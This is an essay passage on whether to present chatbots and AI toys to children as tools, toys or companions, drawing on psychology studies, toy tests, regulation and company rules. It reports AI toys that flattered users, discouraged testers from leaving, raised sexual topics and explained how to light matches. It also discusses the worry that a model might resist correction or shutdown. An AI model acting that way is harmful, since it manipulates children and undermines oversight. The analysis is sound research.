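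Only part of this account depends on what the user believes the system to be. A woman who thinks of her chatbot as a kind of spreadsheet can still be pleased when it tells her that her poor business plan is excellent. Calling the chatbot a tool would not stop it from flattering her, but changing how developers train it might. Maurich Novelli and colleagues themselves warn that the loop may harm people who use chatbots largely for practical purposes. They recommend that conversational AI support human systems and not replace human relationships, which concerns what people use it for more than what they call it.

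Attachment doesn't depend entirely on believing that a system is humanlike, since some heavy chatbot users felt close to one while denying it human qualities. In Turkle's account, which van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, children form relationships with robots based on how they perceive the robots' behaviour, but an emotional connection with a robot also leads them to see it as humanlike. If so, the effect of correcting that belief once may not last, because the bond can restore it.

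The premise is most convincing for trust in a system's goodwill. A girl who believes a device cares about her has a reason to tell it secrets, and she loses that reason if she stops believing it. In the experiment by van Straten and colleagues, children who were told what a robot lacks trusted its honesty and kindness less, though they felt just as close to it.

The word "tool" may, however, encourage people to trust a system's accuracy. People expect a calculator to give the right answer every time, and few would check it by hand. That could help explain why people who saw the tool video in the experiment by Chen and colleagues reported the highest trust. The British rules were also meant to build trust, not only caution. The retreat set out to introduce robots in ways "likely to engage public trust and confidence", and the third rule treats robots as products that should meet safety standards,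 as household appliances and toys do. But it is much harder to certify everything a language model might say, such as which mushrooms are safe to eat, than to certify that a talking toy won't catch fire.

A defender of the tool frame can reply that people handle many tools, such as chainsaws, with caution. But people know how a chainsaw can hurt them, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are often hard to spot, so the tool frame needs a warning about errors. Explaining how the machine works helps to provide one. The father could say that the device is good for ideas but sometimes makes things up, and that it sounds just as sure when it does.

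### Is it right to deny that the system feels anything?

The second premise has become the most disputed of the four. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) writes without qualification that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and are "internally hollow" engines for completing sequences. Two days earlier, Microsoft had released a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft asserts that the company's AI is "not conscious", rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, and requires the models never to resist correction or shutdown.

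Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment, so the code could affect how the models describe themselves as well as how the company describes them. Jackson's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* reports that Suleyman had already proposed in 2025 that companies should build only AI that doesn't claim experiences, feelings or emotions. The draft code left open how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. This matters for self-presentation because distressed people may be the most likely to ask a chatbot whether it cares.

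Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different position. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and calls questions about Claude's consciousness "deeply uncertain". According to an article in Lawfare, the company has also promised to preserve retired models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to conduct exit interviews with those models.

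Suleyman's description of how the systems work supports part of his conclusion. A model trained on human writing would produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are poor evidence of feeling. But to show that the model feels nothing, he would need an accepted theory of what consciousness requires, and the Lawfare article points out that nobody knows what consciousness is. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), agrees with Suleyman that AI is not conscious and suggests that Anthropic's real strength is anthropomorphism.

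Asking the model won't settle the dispute. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* compares Anthropic's interviews with Claude to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. The philosopher Robert Long, whose organisation Eleos AI Research helps with those interviews, accepts that the answers deserve little weight for now. He thinks the questions are still worth asking, partly because the answers could become more meaningful as models improve. The same objection applies to a Microsoft model that says it is not conscious, because it would be repeating its training. Developers can train a model to talk about satisfaction or discomfort that it doesn't have, as eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* notes, and they can just as easily train it to deny having any.

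Suleyman also argues that a model trained to expect that it may be conscious will act as if it has rights, and that people may then be unable to control it. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, he is objecting to this training, not to any finding that Claude has experiences. He may be right that instilling this belief is dangerous, but the belief could still be true. His argument is also about what developers should tell a model, while framing is about what people should tell users.

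Critics question Microsoft's motives too. The forum post *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"* complains that every author of a paper on these risks works for Microsoft, which could lose money if society began to take AI consciousness seriously. Anthropic also has a product to sell, and an air of mystery may help its sales. These interests are a reason to give less weight to either company's confidence, but they aren't evidence about whether the models feel anything.

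### Saying only what is known

The case for presenting the system as a machine can still hold despite this uncertainty, because it depends only on the weaker form of the second premise. A device that says "I missed you" misleads the girl if nobody has good grounds for the statement, even if nobody can disprove it. The same standard of honesty is a reason not to tell her, as an established fact, that no machine could ever feel anything.

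Uncertainty about whether AI is conscious also gives very little support to particular claims about a chatbot's feelings or loyalty. Even if a language model has some form of experience, it would be a large step to conclude that it spent the afternoon longing for one child to come home. An ordinary chatbot computes a reply when it receives a message and does nothing for the child between messages. Being conscious also would not make it loyal to the child. A shop assistant has feelings and still works for the shop, and a chatbot with feelings could still serve the company that trains it.

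The device could answer the girl's question about loneliness in several ways.

| Answer | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Yes, I missed you all day." | Nothing, apart from the device's own words |
| "No. Machines can't feel anything at all." | A confident view that some developers and philosophers dispute |
| "I'm a computer program. I don't sit and wait for you, and people designed me to sound friendly." | How the system works and how its makers designed it |

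The last answer removes the reason for her worry without saying whether the device is conscious. "Nobody knows whether I have feelings" would also be accurate, but a seven-year-old may well hear it as "maybe I was lonely". If an adult asks directly about consciousness, the device can say more, including that experts disagree and that what it says about itself is weak evidence.

A list of what machines lack also needs to be correct. Van Straten and colleagues told children that their robot lacked intelligence, emotions and self-consciousness. That was reasonable for a robot with a preprogrammed story. But a girl whose chatbot explains fractions better than her teacher will find it hard to believe that the chatbot isn't intelligent, and she may then dismiss what she was told about its lack of feelings.

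Under the fourth premise, little is lost by telling users plainly that a system is a machine, but how much is lost depends on what the system is for. A spelling lesson loses nothing when a child hears that the device is a program. More could be lost for a child who uses a robot for comfort, or whose therapy relies on her wanting to play with it. Pearson and Borenstein, whom van Straten and colleagues quote, argue that promoting children's welfare effectively will require "some degree of bonding" between robot and child. If they are right, presenting the robot in a way that weakened the bond could remove some of the benefit along with the risk.

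## The case for presenting it as a toy or a character

If plain facts about the machine might spoil a comfort or a game, the girl's father can instead tell her that the device plays Barnacle, a retired pirate, and then join in. This is truthful, because playing a pirate is different from being one, and it lets her keep enjoying the character. The toy frame assumes that people can enjoy a social machine as they enjoy a puppet show, feeling for the character while knowing what lies behind it.

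### The pirate and the plastic

Clark and Fischer give the fullest account of this idea in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. People greet robots, talk to them and pity them while knowing that they are machines, which looks irrational. Clark and Fischer explain this by arguing that people treat a robot as a depiction, like a statue or a ventriloquist's dummy, and that anyone can look at a depiction in three ways. A visitor to Florence might point at Michelangelo's *David* and say "that's marble", "that's a statue of David" or "that's David getting ready to fight Goliath", and nobody would find these remarks contradictory.

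Suppose Barnacle announces one evening that his parrot has flown away, and starts to sob.

| Way of looking | The statue | The crying pirate |
|---|---|---|
| The physical object | A block of marble | Plastic, a battery and a speaker playing a sound |
| The depiction | Marble in the shape of a man with a sling | A sobbing noise and a drooping head that stand for crying |
| The character | David, about to fight Goliath | An old pirate who misses his parrot |

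Parts of the toy correspond to parts of the character. The noise from the speaker is the pirate's sob, and when the battery dies, the sobbing stops. But some parts of the toy aren't part of the character, such as the screws in Barnacle's back, and the girl will ignore them without anyone telling her to.

When she strokes him and tells him not to cry, Clark and Fischer would say that she is acting on two layers. On the first, a child strokes a piece of plastic while a speaker makes a noise, and on the second, a girl comforts a pirate. She engages with the second layer by getting absorbed in it, and she appreciates the first by keeping track of what is physically happening. Theatre audiences do the same when Hamlet stabs Polonius. They are horrified, but they know that the actor is unhurt.

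On this account, the girl's pity for the fictional pirate is real. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer cite, about a fifth of 150 students cried at a film clip of a mother grieving for her daughter, so a few tears over Barnacle don't show that the device has fooled the girl. Her later behavior would be better evidence. If she asks her father for new batteries, she still knows Barnacle is a machine, but she may well have forgotten that if she won't go to school because Barnacle would be lonely.

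The theory could also explain why some children believed that Robovie had feelings but saw nothing wrong with selling it. The name "Robovie" can mean the machine or the character, so a child could sensibly have the character in mind when answering the question about feelings and the machine in mind when answering the one about selling.

People can switch quickly between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. An English-speaking robot that served drinks said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, who raised her glass and answered. She then turned to her friends and spoke Danish in front of it, which would have been rude if the robot were a person. Owners of the robot dog Aibo wrote online that they cared about it "as a pal", yet 75% of their posts used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". These cases show that people can hold both views of a robot, but they don't show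 that people are pretending. One owner wrote that the dog was part of the family and "not just a 'toy'". That owner evidently felt close to the dog despite knowing it was a machine, so presenting a robot as a toy may do little to limit closeness.

Some people also don't want to play along. When Robovie greeted the children and offered to shake hands, 97% responded. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% of people returned a robot's greeting, and in one laboratory study only 40% returned the greeting of a robotic wheelchair. A presentation that depends on pretence will probably suit some users much better than others.

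### How well children keep pretend and real apart

By age 2, children use dolls and stuffed animals as pretend characters. At 3 or 4 they can switch between directing a game ("pretend I'm a witch") and acting in it, which takes some grasp of what is pretend and what is real. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor interviewed many children about their imaginary companions and found that they also generally know they made the companion up, and some remind the interviewer of it.

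Children don't always keep pretence and reality separate, though. In experiments that Paul Harris and colleagues published in 1991, children aged 4 and 6 imagined a creature inside an empty box. They said it was only pretend, but some looked in the box after the experimenter left the room.

Clark and Fischer acknowledge that children also take years to understand depictions. Children don't grasp how television represents objects until about 4. By then they know that films show invented worlds, but they don't tell one invented world from another as adults do until 7 or later. Practice at pretending may not protect them, since children who do more role play are more willing to attribute human qualities to animals and robots. Clark and Fischer call it an open question what children understand about social robots at each age.

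The most direct evidence against presenting AI as a toy is Severson's experiment, in which children said they had to pretend about a stuffed dog's feelings but not about a robot's. The father hopes his daughter will treat Barnacle as she treats her stuffed animals.

### Are people really pretending?

The journal printed 29 commentaries on the theory, and several disputed that people are pretending at all. Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor, but they still scream when he chases them. Eng and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after hearing that this would wipe its memories and personality. When the cat asked whether they were really going to do it, people bargained with it and apologised, and one told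 it, "But it has to be done!"

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that they would expect strong reactions, because film-makers and puppeteers design depictions to produce them. Clark says he has shouted "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. They also reject the phrase "mere depictions", which several critics had used, arguing that nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction. The first point is a fair answer to the screams and the apologies, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because pity, fear and bargaining now fit it as well as they fit the view that people take the robot for a real agent.

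Another experiment that Eng and colleagues cite is harder for the theory to explain. People went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line, as they do with other people who misjudge it. An audience may weep for a fictional character such as Hamlet, but it wouldn't change its judgment of a line's length to match his mistake.

Critics who study children make a similar point. Haber and Corriveau (2023), in *Social robots as social learning partners*, argue that children treat robots as sources of information rather than interactive toys. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023) add that many children now grow up with voice assistants and regard them as reliable sources by age 7. They support Kahn and colleagues' idea of a new category, and doubt that such children divide the assistant into a real device and an imaginary character.

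Clark and Fischer respond to studies of this sort partly by challenging the questions used. They argue that people who agree that a hugging pillow has "a mind of its own" are speaking in metaphor, and would say no if asked whether it literally had one. That is plausible for adults and pillows, but less convincing for the children in the closet study, who stood by their answers through a long interview.

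The father can leave some of this dispute to the psychologists. Clark and Fischer describe how people already see robots, whereas presenting a robot as a toy encourages a child to see it in a particular way. This could work even for a child who wouldn't have seen it that way unprompted, a possibility the disputed experiments don't test.

### When the toy supplies its own lines

A harder objection is that when the girl plays with an AI toy, she no longer decides what happens in the game. With an ordinary doll, she speaks both parts, so the doll can't tell her anything she doesn't already know or object when her father calls her to dinner. An AI toy produces its own half of the conversation. It may remember what she told it last week, bring up things she has never heard of and ask her to stay.

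This doesn't by itself refute the depiction theory, because theatre audiences don't write the plays they watch, and a child at a puppet show doesn't know what the crocodile will do next. But in a theatre the story stays on the stage. Clark and Fischer point out that a robot brings its character into the user's surroundings, where the character can do real things. A robot can kick a real ball. When a woman asked a robot concierge where the bathroom was, it told her aisle 13, which was information she could use.

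Barnacle's parrot and his feelings are pretend, but if he tells the girl that the matches are in the kitchen drawer, he is talking about a real drawer and real matches. A child could know perfectly well that no pirate exists and still act on a wrong or dangerous answer.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, objects that robots merge the character and the prop in a way that other depictions don't. Clark and Fischer themselves say that a robot's hidden controls make it harder to identify the people responsible, and that some users may have no idea who they are. A parent working a hand puppet can see a child's face fall and change the story, but the people who set up Barnacle's software never see her face and may earn more if she keeps talking.

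The theory is dated in one respect. In their reply, Clark and Fischer called exchanges with voice assistants "primitive" and wrote that people still could not talk with any computer in the way optimists had predicted around 1970. They were thinking of robots that did one narrow job, such as teaching maths, and could make little small talk. A toy that runs on a language model can talk about almost anything and say many things that no designer has read in advance.

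### What testers heard from AI toys

Several groups have tested such toys. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, examined four for its 2025 safety report. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as a stuffed rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI, which companies market to children aged 3 to 12. According to the blogger Joanne Jacobs, all the toys PIRG tested called themselves the user's friend, buddy or companion. They also told the testers where to find things like matches and knives, and Kumma explained how to light a match. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG reports that two toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving and that one raised sexual ideas the testers had not brought up.

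Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, and rates the risk of AI toys "unacceptable". CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that the toys agreed when told "I think you're my best friend", and said things like "I really look forward to our chats". Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told CapRadio that magical thinking is normal up to about age 5 and quite healthy with ordinary toys. He objected that an AI toy answers back in a way that doesn't represent real interaction well.

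The marketing often matches how the toys talk. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) gives Miko's tagline as "Built to be your new best friend". A shop may stock such a product with dolls and board games, but its maker presents it as a companion. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a toy presented itself as a toy or as a character, such as a pirate.

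These tests have other limits too. PIRG's researchers held the conversations themselves and sometimes steered them towards sex, so the results show what a toy can say but not how often a child would hear it. The tests also didn't measure how "best friend" talk affects a child over months. The National (2025) reports that PIRG also thought chatbots could give children personalised help with learning, and that it cited research in which chatbots improved language skills.

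### Unsafe content and false friendship

In *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's programme on online life, distinguishes two problems. The first is a toy that talks about sex or knives because it isn't working properly, which Cross calls fixable. The second comes "when the tech gets too good" and the toy promises to be a child's best friend.

Kumma's maker, FoloToy, has tried to fix the first problem. *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that the company suspended sales of all its products after PIRG's findings, that OpenAI cut off its access to the model, and that a new version of the bear with updated safeguards later went on sale. It is uncertain whether such safeguards hold. PIRG found that they could fail entirely, and that longer conversations were more likely to turn inappropriate. One company's fixes also don't cover the growing number of other toys.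 In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that in March 2026 PIRG found over 20 toys running on ChatGPT, and that its researchers could build a teddy-bear chatbot in 15 minutes.

A filter that removed every mention of matches would not change the toy's promise of friendship, which is a matter of framing and helps to sell the toy. Some complaints concern both the framing and the toy's behavior. A toy that sounds hurt when the girl wants to stop is presenting itself as a companion, but it is also pressuring her, which would be just as unwelcome from a toy presented as a pirate. Other concerns, such as the toy recording her voice or scanning her face, would remain however the toy was described.

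### Bans, and a rule about pretending to be a friend

On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in chatbots that talk with children over an internet connection. According to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), the ban takes effect 90 days after signing, in late February 2027, and each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day.

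Hochul's stated reasons were mostly about what the toys said. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes her complaint that some were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". Her office also mentioned toys that acted upset when a child had to leave. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented it as a pause for study, with a task force of several agencies to examine the effects on children (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*). Under the original bill text (New York State Senate), officials would also examine the business model, including whether the toys induce users to buy subscriptions or virtual goods. The British group that drafted the robot rules in 2010 had the same fear about robots that claim to have needs.

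Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a similar bill in Congress, one that passed the California Senate and one that failed in Maryland. California's pause on sales of chatbot toys for under-16s is due to begin on 1 January 2027. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that published *AI is not a Toy*, has drafted a model bill that would prohibit all AI toys.

A separate law that Hochul signed in October 2026 comes much closer to regulating framing. It requires companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that these include pretending to be a friend. A chatbot pirate who never claimed to be anyone's friend might satisfy that rule. But from late February, no shop in New York could sell Barnacle if he relied on an online chatbot, even if he described himself honestly.

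The wider ban makes sense if the danger is open-ended conversation with a young child, which no label can make safe. It makes less sense if the danger is mainly the promise of friendship, because it would also remove toys that don't make that promise. Despite its criticism, Common Sense Media thinks better toys could in theory help children develop if they didn't foster emotional dependence, added to human company instead of replacing it, and made clear what AI is and isn't. For Barnacle, that would mean dropping the pirate voice when the girl asks whether he is really her friend, and telling her that he is a toy.

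## The case for presenting it as a companion

People who favour presenting AI as a companion argue that some benefits of a talking machine come through the bond its user forms with it, so a presentation that prevents the bond also removes those benefits. Suppose a girl is about to tell Barnacle, a talking pirate toy, that a classmate has been bullying her. If Barnacle drops the pirate voice and says it is a toy, that is honest, but they worry that she might then keep the bullying to herself.

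This argument would fail if the bond doesn't produce the benefit, or if the presentation doesn't weaken the bond. The second may be true, since the children whom van Straten and colleagues told about their robot's limits felt as close to it as other children did.

### What the bond is supposed to do

The ethicists Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein, whom van Straten and colleagues quote on the need for bonding, make a more cautious case in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability* (2011). They point out that medical care can fill the day of a child with serious impairments and exhaust her parents, leaving little time for play. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in treating play as something people need to flourish, and argue that a robot could give these children more of it.

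But they see bonding with the robot as a risk to manage, and they don't argue that play depends on it. They think it may be wrong to let a child become dependent on a robot before she can understand what it is, and probably unwise to have only a robot feed and hold a baby. They worry less about a child bonding with a robot when she is also bonding with a human caregiver.

In *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health*, Szondy and Fazekas (2024) claim that attachment is a fundamental ingredient of any helping relationship. They rank six jobs a robot might do by how much attachment each requires. From least to most, these are helping with diagnosis (which requires little or none), interviewing, encouraging people to interact with each other, coaching, keeping someone company and therapy. They draw on human psychotherapy, where a client may come to treat the therapist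 as a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore painful experiences.

The article is a theoretical argument, not a trial, and it concedes that many human therapies work without attachment. Its evidence on coaching includes a study in which university students had seven sessions with a small robot called Jibo. Their mood and well-being improved, and they said they felt attached to the robot, but the attachment may not have caused the improvement.

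The ranking is still useful because it implies that many jobs don't need a companion. Szondy and Fazekas put interviewing near the bottom of their scale, and they cite research in which children reported bullying more often to a robot interviewer than to a human one. Children may speak more freely to a robot because it isn't a person who could be shocked or angry. If so, telling the girl that her device is a machine could make her more willing to confide in it.

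Practice may not require presenting the robot as a companion either. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a robot with bad handwriting. Researchers told children that the robot had to write letters to complete a mission and needed their help, so the children practised by correcting it. One child later wrote to ask how the mission was going. That child evidently cared about the robot, but the bond came from the story, and a robot presented as a toy could have a story too.

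The argument is more convincing when the aim is to comfort someone. The same article mentions Huggable, a robot for children in hospital, and a robotic duck that children with cancer can look after and give pretend treatments. For a frightened child, feeling close to the duck may be much of the benefit.

### Learning words with Tega

Learning takes weeks, so a child has to want to come back. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built Tega, a fluffy robot that tells stories and plays word games, to form relationships with young children. *Authenticity and Co-Design*, a chapter from the group, reports a study in which 49 children played language games with Tega once a week for eight weeks. Those who reported a closer relationship with the robot scored higher on vocabulary and story recall.

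This fits the bonding argument, but the causation could be reversed. A child who already speaks well may find Tega easier to talk to and so feel closer to it, and a child who is winning the games may like the robot more. To find out whether closeness helps, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving some children a robot that remembers them and others a robot that teaches the same words but doesn't remember them.

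The same group also studied what children think such a robot is. In *Assessing Children’s Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) asked children to arrange pictures along a line with a woman at one end (position 1) and a table at the other (position 10). In one study, 86 children aged 3 to 8 did this after about 20 minutes with a Tega that a person operated remotely. In another, children aged 4 to 7 did it at the start and end of eight sessions.

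| Average position | After one session (86 children) | Start of eight sessions (46 children) | End of eight sessions (46 children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 2.47 | 2.74 | 2.54 |
| Cat | 4.70 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| Tega | 4.78 | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Teddy bear | 5.95 | 6.04 | 6.41 |
| Computer | 7.63 | 6.93 | 7.26 |

After eight sessions of friendly play, the children placed Tega only 0.15 places closer to the woman. They also answered questions about friendship, scored 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Their score for willingness to be good friends with a robot that had special needs (the researchers were thinking of robots' often poor hearing and understanding) rose from 1.39 to 1.60. The children may have warmed to the robot without changing their minds much about what it was, but changes this small in so few children could be chance.

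In the single-session study, the researchers introduced Tega by name and said that it enjoyed telling stories, which mildly framed it as a companion. Every child heard this introduction, so the results can't show what effect a different one would have had.

### Two kinds of companion

A device can be a companion in at least two ways. It can let the girl believe that the care is mutual, by telling her that it missed her and sounding hurt when she leaves. Or it can be warm and candid. It could remember her spelling test, ask how it went and joke about the word "rhinoceros", but it would also tell her that it is a program. When she mentioned the bullying, it would listen and then encourage her to tell her father.

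Szondy and Fazekas lean towards the mutual kind. Because people warm to dogs more than to robots, they suggest building robots that prefer their owners, greet them happily and show signs of stress when separated. They also see some value in a little disobedience, which might make a robot seem more alive.

*Authenticity and Co-Design* defends some deception of children, depending on who deceives them and why. A parent may hide vegetables in a child's dinner, but a food company shouldn't secretly put them in a snack, because that decision belongs to the parents. The chapter therefore argues that parents, teachers and children should help decide what kind of relationship a robot offers. By this standard, the girl's father might reasonably let her believe for a while that the device is fond of her. The manufacturer would have no right to make that choice for him, especially if her belief increased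 sales.

A child who thinks a robot can like her may also think it can dislike her. Pearson and Borenstein recount a case from Sherry Turkle's research in which a child felt hurt because she thought a malfunctioning robot was refusing to talk to her. A companion that is candid about what it is gives the child another explanation for its silence. This candor also answers most of the objection that companions deceive their users, but a candid companion can't offer any comfort that depends on believing that someone cares.

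### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The written rules of two leading AI companies are close to the candid version. Under Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. It may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while helping that person find support elsewhere. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, and the constitution rules out even white lies.

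In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, with a section on users' real-world ties. The new section says models should support people's connections with others, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion, and avoid language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance. When users ask whether the model is conscious, the Model Spec recommends treating the question as unresolved rather than answering yes or no.

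Anthropic's test of reflection relies heavily on the user's own judgment, while OpenAI's section focuses more on how the user's other relationships are faring. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and is glad that he does might endorse the habit on reflection, but OpenAI's section would still give the model a reason to ask about his friends. Under Anthropic's rules the model would probably ask too, because they also mention other sources of support. A seven-year-old can hardly judge which kinds of reliance she would endorse on reflection, so the state of her friendships is the better guide.

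Both companies revise these documents, and a rule about warmth doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it over months of conversation. Other businesses also build products on these models and give them their own personalities.

### False friends, paying customers and absent parents

Critics of companion machines say that the friendship is false, because a friend can be hurt, can give something up for you and could have chosen someone else. *Authenticity and Co-Design* argues that there are different kinds of relationships. A dog doesn't care about a thoughtful note, but nobody concludes that a girl's relationship with her dog is unreal. This example shows that human friendship isn't the only standard. But a dog seeks out its owner, and there is no good evidence that a chatbot wants anyone's company. A candid companion can admit this and avoid calling itself a friend, although its user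 may still call it one.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. An article in *American Scientist* argues that attachment to a robot is not usually a problem in itself, but that a company could exploit it to extract private information or sell upgrades. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, add that designers' aesthetic choices can intensify people's tendency to bond with machines. A government ban on advertising through a child's robot would not remove the conflict. If a company earns money for as long as the girl keeps using the device, it may lose a customer when the companion succeeds in sending her out to play with her friends.

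In discussing whether robots will displace people, Pearson and Borenstein compare them with television and video games, and say the main concern is a lack of moderation. They also point out that the alternative to a robot isn't always an attentive adult. A 17-year-old told Turkle that he would prefer a robot's undivided attention to his father's, which was always split between him and a phone. But a robot could also make it easier for such a father to stay on his phone. Borenstein and colleagues report Turkle's fear that people who bring in robots to help with care will become spectators. To find out whether robots displace people, researchers would need records of how families spend their time before and after a robot arrives, because a child's enthusiasm for the robot doesn't show that she sees less of other people.

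The evidence is mixed on whether a companion attracts more misplaced trust than a tool does. *Child-Robot Relationship Formation* (2019), a review of 86 papers, found that children felt closer to robots that were responsive and interacted with them emotionally, but findings on what makes children trust a robot were inconsistent. People can also overtrust a robot that nobody has presented as a friend. Borenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room, sometimes by way of the wrong room, and then led them during a staged emergency. People followed it even after it had guided them badly, and often said they thought it knew more than they did.

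### The end of Moxie

A companion can also disappear. Moxie was a robot sold by the American company Embodied to help children learn turn-taking, eye contact, empathy and control of their emotions through play. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe it as blue and about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight, so that children would see it as a friend rather than an authority. They report that marketers of such robots play down the word "robot" and promise parents a companion that is "always patient, always present". Since 2020 Moxie had taken part in more than 4 million conversations and reached tens of thousands of American families.

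Part of the appeal was that a robot could be available at any hour. Longreads (2026), summarizing a magazine story by Sara Harrison, notes that overworked therapists and exhausted parents cannot be. But Moxie depended on Embodied's servers, and in late 2024 the company ran out of money and announced it was closing. It sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children. Families posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. A project called OpenMoxie let people keep the robots running from a home computer, but it required programming skills most parents didn't have.

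In August 2025 Yang and colleagues searched social media for such videos. They found 11 that dealt directly with the shutdown, chose four that showed distressed children and edited them into a four-minute film. They showed it to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. People most often named the company, but they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many thought the robot should have been able to do basic things without the company's servers. One participant complained that its makers had programmed it to "more or less simulate death".

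Democrats tended to hold the company responsible and wanted legislation. Republicans put more responsibility on parents who had let their children become dependent, and one suggested that customers could pay $10 a month to keep the robot working. Participants with children talked about guiding a child through the loss, while those without were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot. Participants were almost evenly split on whether the service should have had to continue. Some opponents said a bankrupt company can't run servers, and others thought the attachment was unhealthy and shouldn't go on.

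The study is about public opinion. The researchers chose the clips because the children in them were upset, so the film cannot show how many Moxie owners grieved or for how long. The researchers did not seek out families who had lost a Moxie, and dividing the 72 participants by party or parenthood leaves small groups.

Grief alone doesn't show emotional dependence. Children also cry when a dog dies, as one parent in the study pointed out. But unlike a dog's death, the loss of a robot can result from a company's failure. Yang and colleagues propose that companies should have to plan for closure before they sell such a robot, for example with insurance or money held in reserve, and should warn parents about attachment before they buy.

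These duties would also apply to a candid companion, because a child can miss something she knows is a machine. Adults have mourned discontinued robots such as Jibo while acknowledging that the robots were artificial. Szondy and Fazekas count separation anxiety among the signs of attachment, so by their account we should expect a robot that forms a therapeutic bond to cause some distress when it goes. This loss can happen without a bankruptcy, since a child may have to leave Huggable behind when she goes home from hospital.

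### Can a companion stay both warm and candid?

Some evidence suggests that people can treat an AI as a companion without coming to see it as human. Children who played with the robot Tega for eight weeks still placed it between a cat and a computer. The heavy chatbot users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to systems that they said lacked "real" human qualities. However, neither group was assigned to hear candid statements from a warm machine, and adults with firm views about chatbots may not be a good guide to how a seven-year-old girl would respond.

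The worry is that, after months of friendly afternoons with the device, being told once that it is artificial will have little effect on how a child treats it. The girl might still give the right answer if her father asked what the device is, but confide in it as though it would keep her secrets out of loyalty. Yang and colleagues suggest regular reminders that a robot is artificial, so she would at least hear this more than once. But a child can learn to ignore a reminder, and one that interrupts her while she is crying may feel like a rejection.

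A fair test would vary how warmly a system behaves and how candidly it describes itself, then follow its users for months. It would need to record what they believe about the system, whether they act on its mistakes and how much time they spend with other people. If candid descriptions remain effective when the system is warm, users who hear them should stay close to it without coming to believe that it cares about them. If not, these users should gradually come to resemble those who never heard the descriptions.

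## Does the benefit depend on companionship? Evidence from autism therapy

Trials of robots in autism therapy don't provide that test, but they address the closely related question of whether a child who enjoys practising with a robot gets on better with people afterwards. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves repetitive behaviour and narrow interests. Therapists use robots to help autistic children practise skills such as asking for things, taking turns and following another person's gaze. Presenting the robot as a machine or a toy could weaken the therapy if children benefit because they regard it as a friend, but if they benefit for some other reason, therapists could present it that way with little harm to the therapy.

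### Why therapists use robots, and for what

A robot can greet a child in the same words and the same tone every time, and its face shows far fewer signals at once than a human face. Many autistic children also like robots. *Collaborative Research Project* (Kostrubiec and Kruck, 2020) describes two theories of why robots might help these children. One is that autistic children find other people's approval less rewarding than most children do, so coloured lights may motivate them more than hearing "well done". The other is that they take in more information than they can comfortably handle, and that a simpler partner causes them less anxiety.

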